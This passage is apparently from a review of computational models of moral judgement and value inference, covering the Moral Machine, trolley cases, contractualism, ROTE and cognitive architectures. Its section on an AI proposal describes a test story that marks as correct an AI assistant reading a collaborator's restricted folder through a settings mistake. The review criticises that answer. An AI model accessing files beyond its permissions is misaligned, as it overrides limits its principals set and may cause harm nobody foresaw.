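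One simulation modelled how values would change if each generation learned from the last. The society started out favouring kin and in-group members. In each generation, some people became attached to somebody new, chosen at random. When 5% did so, little changed. At 15%, impartial principles took over after many generations, and at 25% they dominated after three. When people mostly formed attachments to people they already had contact with, impartial principles took about ten generations to dominate, even at 25%. Without internal alignment, values showed almost no change at any of these percentages.

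The researchers also simulated a society that started with impartial values and gave its members new attachments within their own groups. The society stayed impartial, because impartial principles already value the people in one's own group. The researchers call this a "moral ratchet", but the test included only positive attachments. In another simulation, a learner with impartial values who came to hate one person shifted to narrower principles.

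These results all follow from the model's assumptions and use no data from real societies. The researchers set the attachments by hand instead of modelling how they form. Historical or survey data could test the predicted effect of contact between groups.

### Driverless-car dilemmas

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied the hierarchical part of this approach to the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a child and two adults.

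The model describes the people each option would save by 18 features, such as being old, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. It gives each respondent a weight for every feature and adds them up. Suppose a respondent gives each person a weight of 1, with an extra 0.5 for a child, −0.2 for being old and −0.3 for crossing on red. Then

swerving saves the pedestrians: 3 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.3) = 1.5

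staying saves the passengers: 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

The difference is −2, so the model gives a 12% probability that the respondent will choose to swerve.

Each visitor judges only 13 dilemmas in a session, which is very little evidence for estimating 18 weights. The hierarchical model helps by assuming that people in the same country or culture have similar weights. It also learns which weights are correlated, so if a respondent protects infants, it can infer that they probably protect pregnant women too.

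Kim and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 respondents who had each made 13 judgements. They fitted it to the first eight judgements from samples of 4 to 128 respondents and predicted the remaining five. They compared it with three simpler models. The first gave each of the 20 types of character, such as "old man", its own weight instead of weighting the features that characters share. The second used the features but gave everyone the same weights. The third fitted each respondent's weights using only that person's judgements, so it didn't improve as the sample grew. Shared features, individual weights and the hierarchy each improved accuracy.

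The model was not fitted to response times, but in 22,451 judgements by 1,727 people in the United States, respondents took longer on the dilemmas where it gave the two options similar probabilities. We would expect this if the model's probabilities reflect how difficult people find each dilemma, though another model that predicted choices equally well might show the same pattern.

The weighted sum subtracts the same amount for crossing on red whether the pedestrian is an adult or a small child. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) looks for what such models miss, using 15.2 million Moral Machine dilemmas about two groups of pedestrians. The method trains a flexible machine-learning model on these data and uses it to guide improvements to a simple, readable model of choice. With so many judgements, researchers can look for combinations of features they wouldn't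 have thought to include.

These models involve little planning. Each dilemma is a single choice whose outcomes are certain, and respondents say what a car should do rather than act themselves. Their answers are therefore better evidence of moral judgement than Dana's behaviour is, but the dilemmas leave out much of what people ordinarily consider, such as why somebody acted.

### Intended and foreseen harm

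Philosophers use trolley cases to separate an action's outcome from the intention behind it. In the side-track case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. In the loop-track case, the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still hit the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. In both cases, switching saves five people and kills one.

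The two cases differ in the bystander's plan. In the side-track case, her plan would have worked just as well if the person on the track had been elsewhere, so she foresees his death without intending it. In the loop case, the plan would have failed without him. His death is the means of saving the others, so she intends it. A model can represent this difference only if it scores more than outcomes. It could represent the plan as well, and subtract 1 for every death and a further 2 for a death that the plan requires. Switching then scores 5 − 1 = 4 on the side track and 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 on the loop.

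*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) notes that people are much more willing to divert a trolley than to push somebody in front of one. Pushing uses the victim as a means, but it also involves physical contact, which affects judgements too. The loop case is a cleaner test of intention because the bystander pulls a lever in both that case and the standard switch case.

Observers can't see a person's intentions, so they have to infer them. *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) represents a decision as a diagram of actions and their outcomes, uses inverse planning to infer which outcomes the person intended, and then computes how permissible the action was.

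The inference depends on what else the person could have done. Suppose the one person on the side track is the bystander's rival. Each death lowers her utility by 1, unless she has a grudge, in which case her rival's death raises it by 2. The prior probability of a grudge is 5%, and β = 3. If her only options are to switch or do nothing, she will almost certainly switch with or without a grudge, so switching is almost no evidence of one. Now suppose there is also an empty track. The probability that she sends the trolley towards her rival is then about 5% without a grudge and over 99% with one. If she does so, the probability that she has a grudge rises from 5% to 53%, even though she has pulled a lever, saved five people and killed one, just as in the first version.

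Even without the empty track, she might switch for a bad reason. One of the three studies in Kleiman-Weiner's thesis concerns people who do the right thing for the wrong reasons. Many people would say that switching was permissible and still think badly of a bystander who was glad of an excuse to harm someone. A model therefore has to evaluate the action separately from the person.

### Learning the rules

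People also judge actions by rules, such as "don't take what isn't yours". A visitor can use Bayes' rule to learn the local rules from other people's behaviour. Suppose she sees people walk round a lawn when crossing it would be quicker. She starts with a 10% probability that there is a rule against walking on the grass, and assumes that 90% of people would obey it. Without a rule, somebody for whom the detour lowers utility by 2 would take it only 12% of the time (with β = 1).

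After one person walks round, the probability of a rule is 46%, and after two it is 86%. If a third person then walks straight across, it falls to 42%. Under ordinary inverse planning, the visitor would try to explain the detours by what each walker wants. Here she instead considers a single rule that many people with different wants might be following, so what she learns from one person helps her predict the next.

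Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built a model of this kind, in which an observer infers norms by watching agents whose actions those norms constrain. A small logical grammar generates the possible norms, much as And, Or and Then generate possible desires.

The visitor could be wrong in familiar ways. The grass might be wet, in which case everybody has the same private reason to avoid it. Seeing someone scold the third walker would be better evidence of a rule than another detour. (Some researchers have built models of moral judgement within cognitive architectures instead, and those belong with the methods that don't invert a planner.)

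### What if everyone did that?

Rules learned from behaviour don't help when a situation is new. Suppose 20 households fish in a lake, and a shop starts selling a larger net. The fish can recover as long as no more than five households use the larger nets. One household wants to buy one, and nobody else has one yet.

A single larger net does no harm, so counting the consequences of this one purchase gives the same answer however many other people are interested. No existing rule covers the net either. Universalising means judging the purchase by what would happen if everybody felt free to do the same. If three households want a larger net, buying one is fine because the lake would survive, but if 15 want one, it is wrong for even the first household to buy it because the fish would disappear.

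An experiment should therefore vary the number of interested households. If people judge only by the actual harm, their judgements shouldn't depend on this number. To predict it, an observer needs to know what the other households want, so inverse planning could supply one of the inputs.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe universalisation as a highly simplified form of bargaining. It assumes that everyone will follow the same policy and will accept or reject it by a criterion fixed in advance, such as whether the fish survive. Real fishing communities often bargain over such rules. A single policy for everyone can be a poor solution, and the households might do better to agree to take turns, with five of them using the larger net each year.

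### What would they have agreed to?

In virtual bargaining, people imagine the negotiation they would have. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues give the example of somebody who is hungry and knows that a co-worker keeps granola bars in her desk. He can't ask her, so he considers what she would say if he could. Doctors reason the same way when they operate on an unconscious patient who would presumably consent.

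Game theory offers a precise account of what rational people would agree to. Under the Nash bargaining solution, they choose the arrangement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without an agreement. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person gains nothing and would refuse. An equal split gives them gains of $5 and $10, and the product, 50, is the highest possible. According to Levine and colleagues, experiments have found that people who divide resources together often reach agreements close to this solution and consider them fair.

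The main evidence that people use virtual bargaining in moral judgement comes from a study in which someone can earn a large sum by painting his neighbour's house blue while the neighbour can't be contacted. Three ways of judging give different answers. Suppose the sum is $50,000 and the neighbour would put up with a blue house for anything over $5,000:

- A rule against damaging other people's property forbids it, whatever the sum.
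- Adding up everybody's welfare permits it even if the painter keeps all the money, since $50,000 outweighs a $5,000 loss.
- Virtual bargaining permits it only if the neighbour gets enough to have agreed, which means more than $5,000. The Nash solution would give him $27,500, so that each of them gains $22,500.

Participants' judgements depended on the neighbour's share, and the virtual bargaining model fitted them better than the rule-based or welfare-based accounts. The test is well designed because it separates the total benefit from who receives it. The case is also unusual, because money can settle everything and the reader knows roughly what the neighbour wants. In the granola bar case, the hard part may be knowing whether the co-worker would mind, and a hungry person has a motive to conclude that she wouldn't.

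### Choosing a method by the stakes

Simulating a negotiation takes effort, and a rule usually gives the same answer. Levine and colleagues combine the methods in a theory they call resource-rational contractualism. Contractualism is the view that right and wrong depend on what the people affected would agree to. "Resource-rational" means making good use of limited time, information and mental effort. On this theory, people approximate the ideal agreement, using easier methods when those are good enough.

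The approximations vary in how people reach an agreement and in what it covers:

| What the agreement covers | Actual negotiation | Imagined negotiation | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case only | Neighbours talk it over | Virtual bargaining | Following a precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A health agency sets priorities | Considering how much an action shows that you value someone | Using weights already settled |
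| What people may do | A legislature debates a law | Universalisation | Following a rule |

The weights on other people's welfare in the 2017 model would fall in the middle row. In that model, a learner gets her weights from people she cares about and from her own attachments, whereas this theory treats them as the terms of a mostly unspoken bargain. On this view, an employee who resents his boss for celebrating a colleague's birthday but not his own is asking her to value him more. The theory also explains why a teacher might put his pupils first at school and his parents first on holiday, which a single fixed set of weights can't represent.

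A later version of the AI proposal by Levine and colleagues expresses the choice of method as a formula. The agent picks the method with the highest expected value of

product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method.

Suppose following a rule takes no effort and leaves two people no better or worse off, while simulating a bargain takes effort that subtracts 5 from its score. If the bargain would bring gains of 4 and 3, its score is 4 × 3 − 5 = 7, so it is worth simulating. If the gains would be 1 and 1, its score is 1 × 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent should follow the rule.

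One problem with the formula is that its choice of method depends on the arbitrary units used to measure utility. Measuring one person's utility in units a tenth of the size multiplies all her gains by ten. This doesn't change which bargain the Nash solution selects, but it raises the product in the second case from 1 to 10, so simulating the bargain now scores 5, which is higher than the rule's score. The researchers present the formula as one possible way to express their idea, so this isn't an objection to the general theory, but a working system would need some way to put gains and costs on a common scale.

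Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource rational moral judgment*, provide some direct evidence that people adjust their method to the stakes. They varied the stakes in two moral dilemmas and found that when the stakes were higher, people relied more on an effortful method and less on a general rule. But people often stick to rules even in life-and-death dilemmas. One possible reason is that refusing to calculate makes a person seem more trustworthy, a benefit that the trade-off between effort and accuracy leaves out. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) similarly argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use.

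Showing that people are approximating an agreement is also harder than showing that they are saving effort. Someone trying to maximise total welfare would also follow rules in routine cases and think harder when more was at stake. Evidence like that of Wu and colleagues therefore supports the "resource-rational" half of the theory more than the "contractualism" half. The house-painting study is better evidence for contractualism, because a welfare-maximiser wouldn't care about the neighbour's share.

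Levine and colleagues don't claim to explain all moral judgement. Many people condemn victimless acts, such as eating certain foods, where there is nobody to bargain with, and parents' sense of duty to feed their children doesn't come from a negotiation. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that they still understate how many judgements their theory can't easily explain, including those about animals and people not yet born. He also thinks they overstate how many the rival theories can't explain.

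### The proposal for AI

The 2025 paper proposes that an AI system should normally follow rules, but should simulate what the affected people would agree to when a case is unusual and the stakes are high enough. Because this is a proposal about how AI systems should decide, it needs different evidence from a theory about people. It is one version of a broader case for aligning AI with norms instead of individual preferences.

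Levine and colleagues tested whether language models could follow this advice. They wrote 240 stories in which an AI agent could help people by breaking a rule. In the 120 "hard" stories, breaking the rule would do little harm and benefit everyone involved. In the 120 "easy" ones, it would do serious harm for a small benefit to one person. They gave each story to four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) with four prompts. In one prompt, they asked only for a yes or no. In the other three, they told the model to apply simple rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between those two methods.

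All the prompts produced nearly perfect scores on the easy stories. On the hard ones, models did badly when they applied rules and were almost always right when they simulated a negotiation. Simulating a negotiation also generated the most text, which was the measure of computation. Letting the model choose its method came between the two in both accuracy and computation. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from being able to choose.

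The experiment shows that a prompt can make a model spend more effort on unusual cases, but it is weak evidence that the resulting decisions are right. The researchers defined the correct answer as the one the parties would ideally agree to. In the negotiation prompt, they told the model to treat such an agreement as the moral answer and ignore its other ideas about rights and virtue, so a model that follows the prompt is bound to score well.

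The stories also don't distinguish contractualism from adding up welfare. The correct answer is yes to every story with large benefits and small harms, and no to every story with small benefits and large harms, so a rough estimate of total welfare would get them all right. In a similar story used to develop the prompts, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace one of his absent neighbour's flowers with a plastic one. The correct answer is that he may, although nothing in the story indicates that the neighbour will receive any of the money. Payment to the neighbour was what mattered to people in the house-painting study.

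In one hard story, an AI research assistant needs a single data point to secure a $1 million grant. The data point is in a restricted folder belonging to a collaborator, Dr Chen, who is unreachable. A mistake in the folder's settings lets the assistant read the file, and the story's correct answer is that it should. Dr Chen might well agree, but the assistant can't check this, it works for somebody who wants the grant, and it would be ignoring a limit on what it may access. He might also have reasons for restricting the file that the assistant doesn't know about. An agent that is usually right about what people would accept could still do a lot of damage when it is wrong, and the stories can't measure this because each one states the harms and benefits.

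### Describing moral judgement and justifying it

Even a perfect model of how people judge wouldn't show whether they judge well. If most visitors to the Moral Machine would sacrifice the old to save the young, it doesn't follow that self-driving cars should. The same objection applies to contractualism. People often judge by imagining agreements, but we can't derive what an AI system ought to do from that psychological fact alone.

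The AI proposal answers this with a separate moral argument. Levine and colleagues argue that people with different values can all endorse principles they reach through a fair process, which prevents one group from imposing its views on the rest. The psychological research then has the more modest role of suggesting shortcuts that a machine could use and helping it interpret rules that people wrote with exceptions in mind. For example, a doctor arriving in her own car might be an exception to a sign reading "emergency vehicles only".

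This is a reasonable answer to the charge of deriving "ought" from "is", but the moral argument then needs its own defence. In their psychological work, Levine and colleagues raise the difficulty that bargaining favours whoever can most easily walk away. A worker with no other options might agree to terrible pay and conditions, and the Nash solution predicts this kind of agreement. Both sides are better off than without a deal, yet many people would call it exploitation. The AI proposal requires agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, but the employer need not have used any of these.

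*Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026) responds to 27 commentaries on the psychological theory and reports using their criticisms to revise it. The AI proposal is also flexible about its moral foundations. It allows other standards of agreement, such as principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and leaves room for researchers who prefer a different moral theory to design approximations of that theory that take little computation. A utilitarian could therefore accept the advice about when an AI system should stop and think but disagree about which moral considerations it should weigh.

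## Models that do not invert a planner

A colleague who buys a coffee at nine every morning may do so without weighing anything up. Inverse planning would explain the purchase by how much she values the coffee, but anyone who has noticed the habit can predict tomorrow's purchase without that explanation. Some models of behaviour similarly replace the planner with visible cues, short scripts, simple rules for comparing options or memories of earlier choices. Many are faster than inverse planning, and some predict behaviour better, but several reveal very little about what a person values.

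### Cues and neural networks

A cue-based model infers a desire directly from visible behaviour. It might estimate how much the student likes each truck from how far he walks towards it, using weights that researchers fit to viewers' ratings. Applying the weights takes almost no computation, and the results can be good. In the first maze experiment, a rule based only on the latest move did nearly as well as the best planning model.

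However, the weights don't include why a cue matters. Suppose roadworks force the student to walk away from the Mexican truck before he can turn towards it. A planner that includes the roadworks will treat the detour as evidence that he really wants Mexican food. A cue-based model will treat the first part of his walk as evidence against that preference, unless somebody collects new ratings and refits the weights.

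Neural networks can pick up cues that nobody has thought to list. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) introduced ToMnet, a system of three networks. The first condenses an agent's past behaviour into a list of numbers that describes its character. The second condenses the agent's behaviour so far in the current episode into another list. The third combines the two lists to predict what the agent will do next. ToMnet has no built-in concepts of goals, beliefs or effort, so it has to learn whatever it needs of them from examples.

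ToMnet's tests included a version of the Sally–Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To predict where Sally will look for the marble, an observer has to allow for her false belief that it is still in the basket. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, accept that these simulations show theory of mind developing in ToMnet, but point out that nobody checked the results against human observers.

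Ying and colleagues did make such a check for SocialGNN, the network they trained on animations of agents pushing circles. It never identified the right relationship between two agents trying to move the same circle to different places. Agents in a tug-of-war move together, much as partners carrying the circle would, and SocialGNN often classified them as partners. The physics-based planning model, SIMPLE, got 91% of these relationships right, because two simulated agents with a shared destination don't produce the irregular movements of a tug-of-war. Cues have been better predictors of more basic judgements, such as whether a moving shape looks alive, acts on purpose or is interacting with another.

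Training a network to identify people's values also requires examples in which those values are known. SocialGNN learned from simulated agents whose goals the researchers had set, but nobody has such data for real people. A network trained on what observers say about people's desires will reproduce the observers' mistakes. A network trained to predict actions, such as ToMnet, may contain information about values, but only in unlabelled lists of numbers.

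The strongest argument for networks is speed. SIMPLE has to run many simulations to interpret one scene, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this probably isn't how people recognise a chase or a fight at a glance. They plan to train a network to reproduce SIMPLE's conclusions directly, a technique called amortised inference. MindZero similarly uses inverse planning to train a language model. If the network proved accurate, that would also be evidence for the planning model.

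### Behaviour as code

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, propose that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, and that a computer can predict what people will do by inferring which script they are following. For example, a pedestrian will probably wait for the green light and then cross, so a driver can predict whether she will step into the road without knowing where she is going.

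ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables) gives a language model a record of someone's behaviour and has the model write up to 30 short Python programs that might have produced that behaviour. A program's prior is the probability that the language model gave to its text. Each program predicts exactly one action at every step, and ROTE allows a small probability of error. Bayes' rule then gives each program's posterior probability, and ROTE weights the programs' predictions of the next action by these probabilities.

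Suppose there are six possible actions and the chance of error is 0.1. The predicted action then has a probability of 0.9 and each of the other five has 0.02. If one program matches 18 of the last 20 actions and another matches 15, those 20 actions are (0.9 / 0.02)³, or about 91,000, times as probable under the first program. The calculation resembles inverse planning, but its hypotheses are programs instead of desires.

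The researchers tested ROTE in two simulated settings. In a grid with walls and coloured blocks, agents followed ten scripts, such as patrolling the walls clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner. Ten people then acted out their own interpretations of the same scripts. In a household simulator, agents controlled by a language model did chores such as tidying toys. The inverse planning baseline was AutoToM, which gets its goals and probabilities from a language model. The table shows how often the best version of each method was right about the next ten actions in the grid, or the next tool an agent would use in the household.

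| Behaviour | ROTE | AutoToM | Language model alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in the grid | 52% | 20% | 34% | 17% |
| People in the grid | 33% | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Household agents | 54% | 5% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE was clearly the most accurate, but the table is weak evidence against inverse planning because AutoToM did little or no better than chance. It scored exactly zero with two of the three language models the researchers tried, probably because it failed to produce usable answers. All three models were small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters. A planner that worked properly in the grid would have been a harder test for ROTE.

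The comparison with neural networks is more convincing. One network, similar in design to ToMnet, was trained on 900 recorded runs of the ten scripts. ROTE predicted both the scripted agents and the people significantly better than this network did, although ROTE was given only the start of the run it was predicting.

Jha and colleagues also report that, on average, ROTE predicted people's next actions as accurately as human observers did. ROTE was better at repetitive patterns, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but the observers were much better at tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The test also suited scripts, because the people in the grid were following scripts from the researchers. People who choose their own activities may be less predictable.

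ROTE takes longer than a trained network, or a language model alone, to predict a single action, because it first has to write programs. Once the programs exist, running them for another hundred steps takes very little time, whereas AutoToM has to generate new text for every step. The programs can also be reused in new environments. After watching an agent patrol one grid for 20 steps, ROTE predicted its next ten actions in a different grid better than the other methods did, though less accurately than in the original grid.

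The programs are much less useful as evidence about values. Jha and colleagues state that their method predicts actions, not beliefs or goals. A script for walking clockwise along a wall would fit a security guard, a jogger and somebody looking for a lost ring equally well. Predicting what each would do if the ring turned up would require knowing why they were walking. A readable program can also be a poor description of the agent. In one example from the household simulator, the program selects the "explore" tool whenever it is available, whatever chore the agent is supposed to be doing.

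A script has one advantage in cases like the smoker who wants to quit, because it can predict that she will smoke after lunch without implying that she is glad to. But an assistant that had only the script would have no basis for deciding whether to buy her cigarettes or nicotine patches.

### Simple rules for comparing options

People often simplify a decision before making it. When choosing between two patients for a kidney transplant, someone might consider whether each has dependants but ignore how many. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to infer such rules from people's choices. Participants said which patient should get the kidney, so the values here are judgements of what is right.

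Their model has two stages. In the first, an "editing rule" for each feature turns the facts into points. A rule might ignore the feature, count it only above a threshold, or give each extra unit less weight than the last. In the second stage, the model adds up the points and compares the totals:

P(choosing patient 1) = σ(points for patient 1 − points for patient 2).

The function σ turns the difference into a probability. The usual version is softmax choice with β = 1, so a difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%.

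Suppose a person gives a patient one point for having any dependants and one point for having waited more than six years. Patient A has one dependant and has waited seven years, so she gets 2 points. Patient B has four dependants and has waited two years, so he gets 1. The model gives a 73% probability that the person chooses A. A weighted sum with 0.5 points per dependant and 0.1 per year of waiting would give A 1.2 points and B 2.2, favouring B by the same margin. The two models could still agree on most ordinary cases.

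Cousins and colleagues derive the two stages from a short list of assumptions about choice:

- The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
- The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. If both of these are 73%, the usual version gives 88%.
- For any patient and any probability, there is some possible patient whom the person would choose over the first with that probability. This is a technical condition.
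- The effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one alone. A weaker version exempts certain features, which can alter how the others count.

They describe these assumptions as weaker than those of classical choice theory, and stress that the second doesn't by itself imply a single underlying utility function. But they also prove that the first three together imply that every patient has a score and that choices depend only on the difference between scores. The model therefore involves no planning, but it still has something very like a utility function. It differs from an ordinary weighted sum mainly in how it turns the facts into scores.

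The real data came from 15 people in one study and 40 in another. The patients in the first study differed in their number of dependants, the years of life they would gain, how much they drank and how many crimes they had committed. In the second, the features included time on the waiting list, obesity and working hours after the transplant. The researchers also simulated 1,000 choices for each of five decision-makers who used rules that people had described in interviews. They fitted a separate model to each person using 70% of the choices and tested it on the rest. The table shows the average accuracy of their best version and three standard methods.

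| Method | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model predicted people's real choices about as well as logistic regression, which uses no thresholds, so these results can't show that people use thresholds. The simulations show that the model can recover thresholds when they exist, but the researchers gave the simulated people the kinds of rule that the model was designed to find.

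The model is more useful for suggesting what to ask a particular person. One participant, P4, seemed to ignore crimes and to care much more about the difference between no dependants and one than between one and two. Years of life gained mattered only for patients with no dependants. Logistic regression missed this last pattern, although its accuracy for P4 was almost the same (76%, against 78% for the two-stage model). Somebody could ask P4 whether they really think a longer life shouldn't count for a patient with dependants. Cousins and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people recognise or trust the rules the model attributes to them.

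Another useful test would be to show participants pairs like A and B, on which the two models disagree. The model also cannot predict how P4 would treat a feature absent from the data it was fitted to, such as having donated a kidney in the past.

### Memory, attention and drives

Cognitive architectures model how a mind produces a choice as well as which choice it makes. In ACT-R, small stores called buffers hold the current goal, what the person is looking at and whatever she has just remembered. When several rules of the form "if this, then do that" match the contents of the buffers, the model usually applies the one with the highest estimated usefulness. A hungry person can't choose a food truck that has never come to her attention, but if she notices one, a rule might make her recall her last meal there, and that memory might trigger another rule that makes her join the queue.

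Other architectures arrange these parts differently. Soar proposes several actions and compares them, and if it can't decide, it sets a subgoal of finding out more. CLARION adds drives, such as hunger and the need to belong, which set goals, and it pursues those goals using learned habits and explicit rules. In LIDA, parts of the current situation compete for attention several times a second, and the winner becomes available to the rest of the system. In these designs, a person's values may be spread across drives, memories and the learned usefulness of rules rather than stored in one place.

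Instance-based learning is a theory of choice that borrows ACT-R's account of memory. Each memory, or instance, records a situation, an action and how well it turned out. In the simplified version that Nguyen and Gonzalez use, three formulas turn memories into a choice:

activation = ln Σ (time since each occurrence)^(−d) + noise

probability of retrieval ∝ exp(activation / τ)

value of an action = Σ (probability of retrieval × outcome).

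Recent and frequent experiences have higher activation. The number d sets how quickly memories fade, and τ sets how strongly the most active memories dominate. The person chooses the action with the highest value.

Suppose a woman had a lunch worth 10 at a café nine days ago and one worth 2 yesterday. With the standard settings (d = 0.5 and τ of about 0.35), and ignoring the noise, the bad lunch has a 96% chance of retrieval, so the café is worth only 2.3 to her. If she stays away for ten days, the two memories become closer in relative age, and the café's value rises to 4.5. She might go back, although neither the café nor her taste has changed. An observer who assumed fixed utilities and no effect of memory would have to treat her return as a change of taste or a random slip.

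Nguyen and Gonzalez used the theory to build an observer of other agents. In their experiments, a simulated agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid with four coloured objects, one far more rewarding to it than the others. The observer stored the agent's behaviour in memory, then predicted its first step in a new grid and the object it would take there. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

The observer picked the right object 60% of the time in simple grids, where the preferred object was at most one step further away than the nearest alternative, and 35% of the time in complex grids, where it was at least four steps further away. Its accuracy on the first step was 55% in simple grids and 34% in complex ones. Accuracy was lower in complex grids partly because the agents, which were still imperfect learners, often took a closer object than the one they preferred. The observer inferred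 an agent's preferences from how often the agent had taken each object, so it treated these mistakes as evidence of what the agent wanted. An inverse planning model would at least account for the distance to each object.

The observer may still be a good model of people, who can make the same mistake. Nguyen and Gonzalez asked 198 participants to watch agents in 20 grids and then make predictions for six new ones. The participants also did worse in complex grids, and their average accuracy wasn't significantly different from the observer's. The model's use of standard memory settings, rather than settings fitted to the participants, counts in its favour. But the evidence is thin, because the study compared only average accuracy at each level of difficulty, and two observers can both be right half the time while disagreeing about most individual grids. The model had also learned from 500 episodes,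 while the participants had seen only 20.

A second experiment adapted the Sally–Anne test. An agent that preferred the blue object had to visit a star first, and the objects sometimes swapped places while it was away. The agent saw the swap if it happened within two squares. Otherwise, the agent went back to where the blue object had been. The experiment compared the observer's predictions with what the simulated agents did, so it can't show whether people reason about false beliefs in the same way as the observer.

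Later work applies the theory directly to human behaviour. *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions* (2024) fills the model's memory with people's past decisions to predict their next ones. In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez combine the theory with levels of strategic thinking, where an agent at each level plans its response to a partner one level below. They propose that an AI system and a person will coordinate well if their levels complement each other and the one at the higher level has an accurate model of its partner.

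MoralDM, a program from Northwestern University, combines two methods to model judgements of right and wrong. The first checks whether a dilemma involves a sacred value, meaning one that people refuse to trade off, and compares total benefits only if it doesn't. For example, someone might refuse to divert a food convoy from one refugee camp to another, even though more people would live, because people in the first camp would die. A weighted sum can represent this refusal only by giving the sacred value an enormous weight. The second method looks for a similar dilemma with a known answer and carries the answer over. But someone has to tell MoralDM which values are sacred, so it models how people apply such values and doesn't discover them.

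*Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (Yuan, 2026) suggests that experts' values form as they settle conflicts between parts of their identity, such as a potter's commitments to tradition and to innovation. This might explain why two potters with the same clay and the same deadline make different pots. Yuan writes the idea as a chain of functions from constraints and identity to action but doesn't specify the functions, so the model can't yet predict what either potter will make.

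### Values as products of learning

All these models represent a value as a preference, a score or a goal. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that we first need a better account of what values are. He begins with reinforcement learning, where the value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from there on. He suggests that the brain groups situations that have led to reward into a concept. The concept then acquires a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and people come to value whatever it covers for its own sake.

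Feelings would spread from one concept to another much as values spread between states in reinforcement learning. Suppose seeing a snake is worth −10 to someone, and 90% of the value carries over at each step away from that event. A visit to the zoo is then worth −9 and an invitation to the zoo −8.1. Sotala cites therapists' observation that someone who fears snakes and keeps turning down such invitations may become anxious about any situation where one might come up.

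He also cites evidence that feelings change with circumstances, as they should if they represent value. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but they both want and like it when they are short of salt. Other studies found that the feelings people attach to images of health-related behaviour, or of nuclear power, predict what they do or support. These are correlations, so they don't show that the feelings produce the choices.

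On this account, a machine could learn someone's values by finding out what she experiences as rewarding, mapping her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and using the map to rank outcomes. The proposal separates liking something from wanting it, which most inverse planning models don't attempt. The smoker, for example, may want a cigarette that she no longer enjoys. Sotala prioritizes liking because it seems closer to what matters to people, but he presents this as a conjecture. It may not hold for someone who wants to finish a difficult book she isn't enjoying.

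Sotala acknowledges that his proposal is too vague to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. He also acknowledges that it wouldn't have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas.

Miriam's flu vaccination suggests one way to test Sotala's account. If vaccination has become pleasant to her in itself, not only as a way to avoid flu, some of its appeal should remain after she learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work. Researchers could measure people's feelings about several familiar routines, remove the benefit of each, and see whether the earlier feelings predict which routines people keep. They would have to make their predictions in advance, because the account allows for both kinds of value and could otherwise explain either result.

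A related but more speculative view is that human values are largely linguistic concepts. On this view, a child learns what "fair" and "loyal" mean mainly by picking up patterns in what other people say, much as a language model learns to predict text. Praise and blame then attach good or bad feelings to these words, and the feelings spread to whatever people mention alongside them. This could explain why people who share one political opinion often share others that are logically unrelated to it. It could also explain why the smoker keeps smoking although she wants to quit. Her wish to quit would come from concepts she learned from other people, and her habit from a simpler system that learns from nicotine.

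Testing this view requires experiments that separate the effects of words from those of experience. Researchers could invent a policy and repeatedly mention it alongside things that participants already approve of, without saying what it would do. If the account is right, participants will come to favour the policy, and perhaps even give up money to support it. Studying people who have lost much of their language after a stroke would be a harder test. If they still help, share and keep promises as before, values must depend on more than the use of language, although the concepts might survive the loss of the words. The account must also explain preferences that appear before speech.

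If it is right, a language model trained on enough human writing should acquire concepts of fairness and loyalty similar to ours. That would help the model understand what people mean by these words, but it would not ensure that the model acts fairly or loyally.

### Comparing the approaches

The table includes inverse planning for comparison. For approaches that researchers have tested, the entries describe the versions they built, and other versions could do better or worse.

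| Approach | Data it needs | Speed | Transfer to new situations | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | A few actions, plus a model of possible goals, costs and beliefs | Slow when there are many goals or long plans | Good if the planner still suits the new setting | High, though fitted numbers can be hard to interpret |
| Visible cues | Ratings to set the weights | Very fast | Poor when the same movement has a different purpose | High, but the weights give no reasons |
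| Neural networks | Hundreds of recorded scenes or runs | Fast after training | Uncertain outside the training examples | Low |
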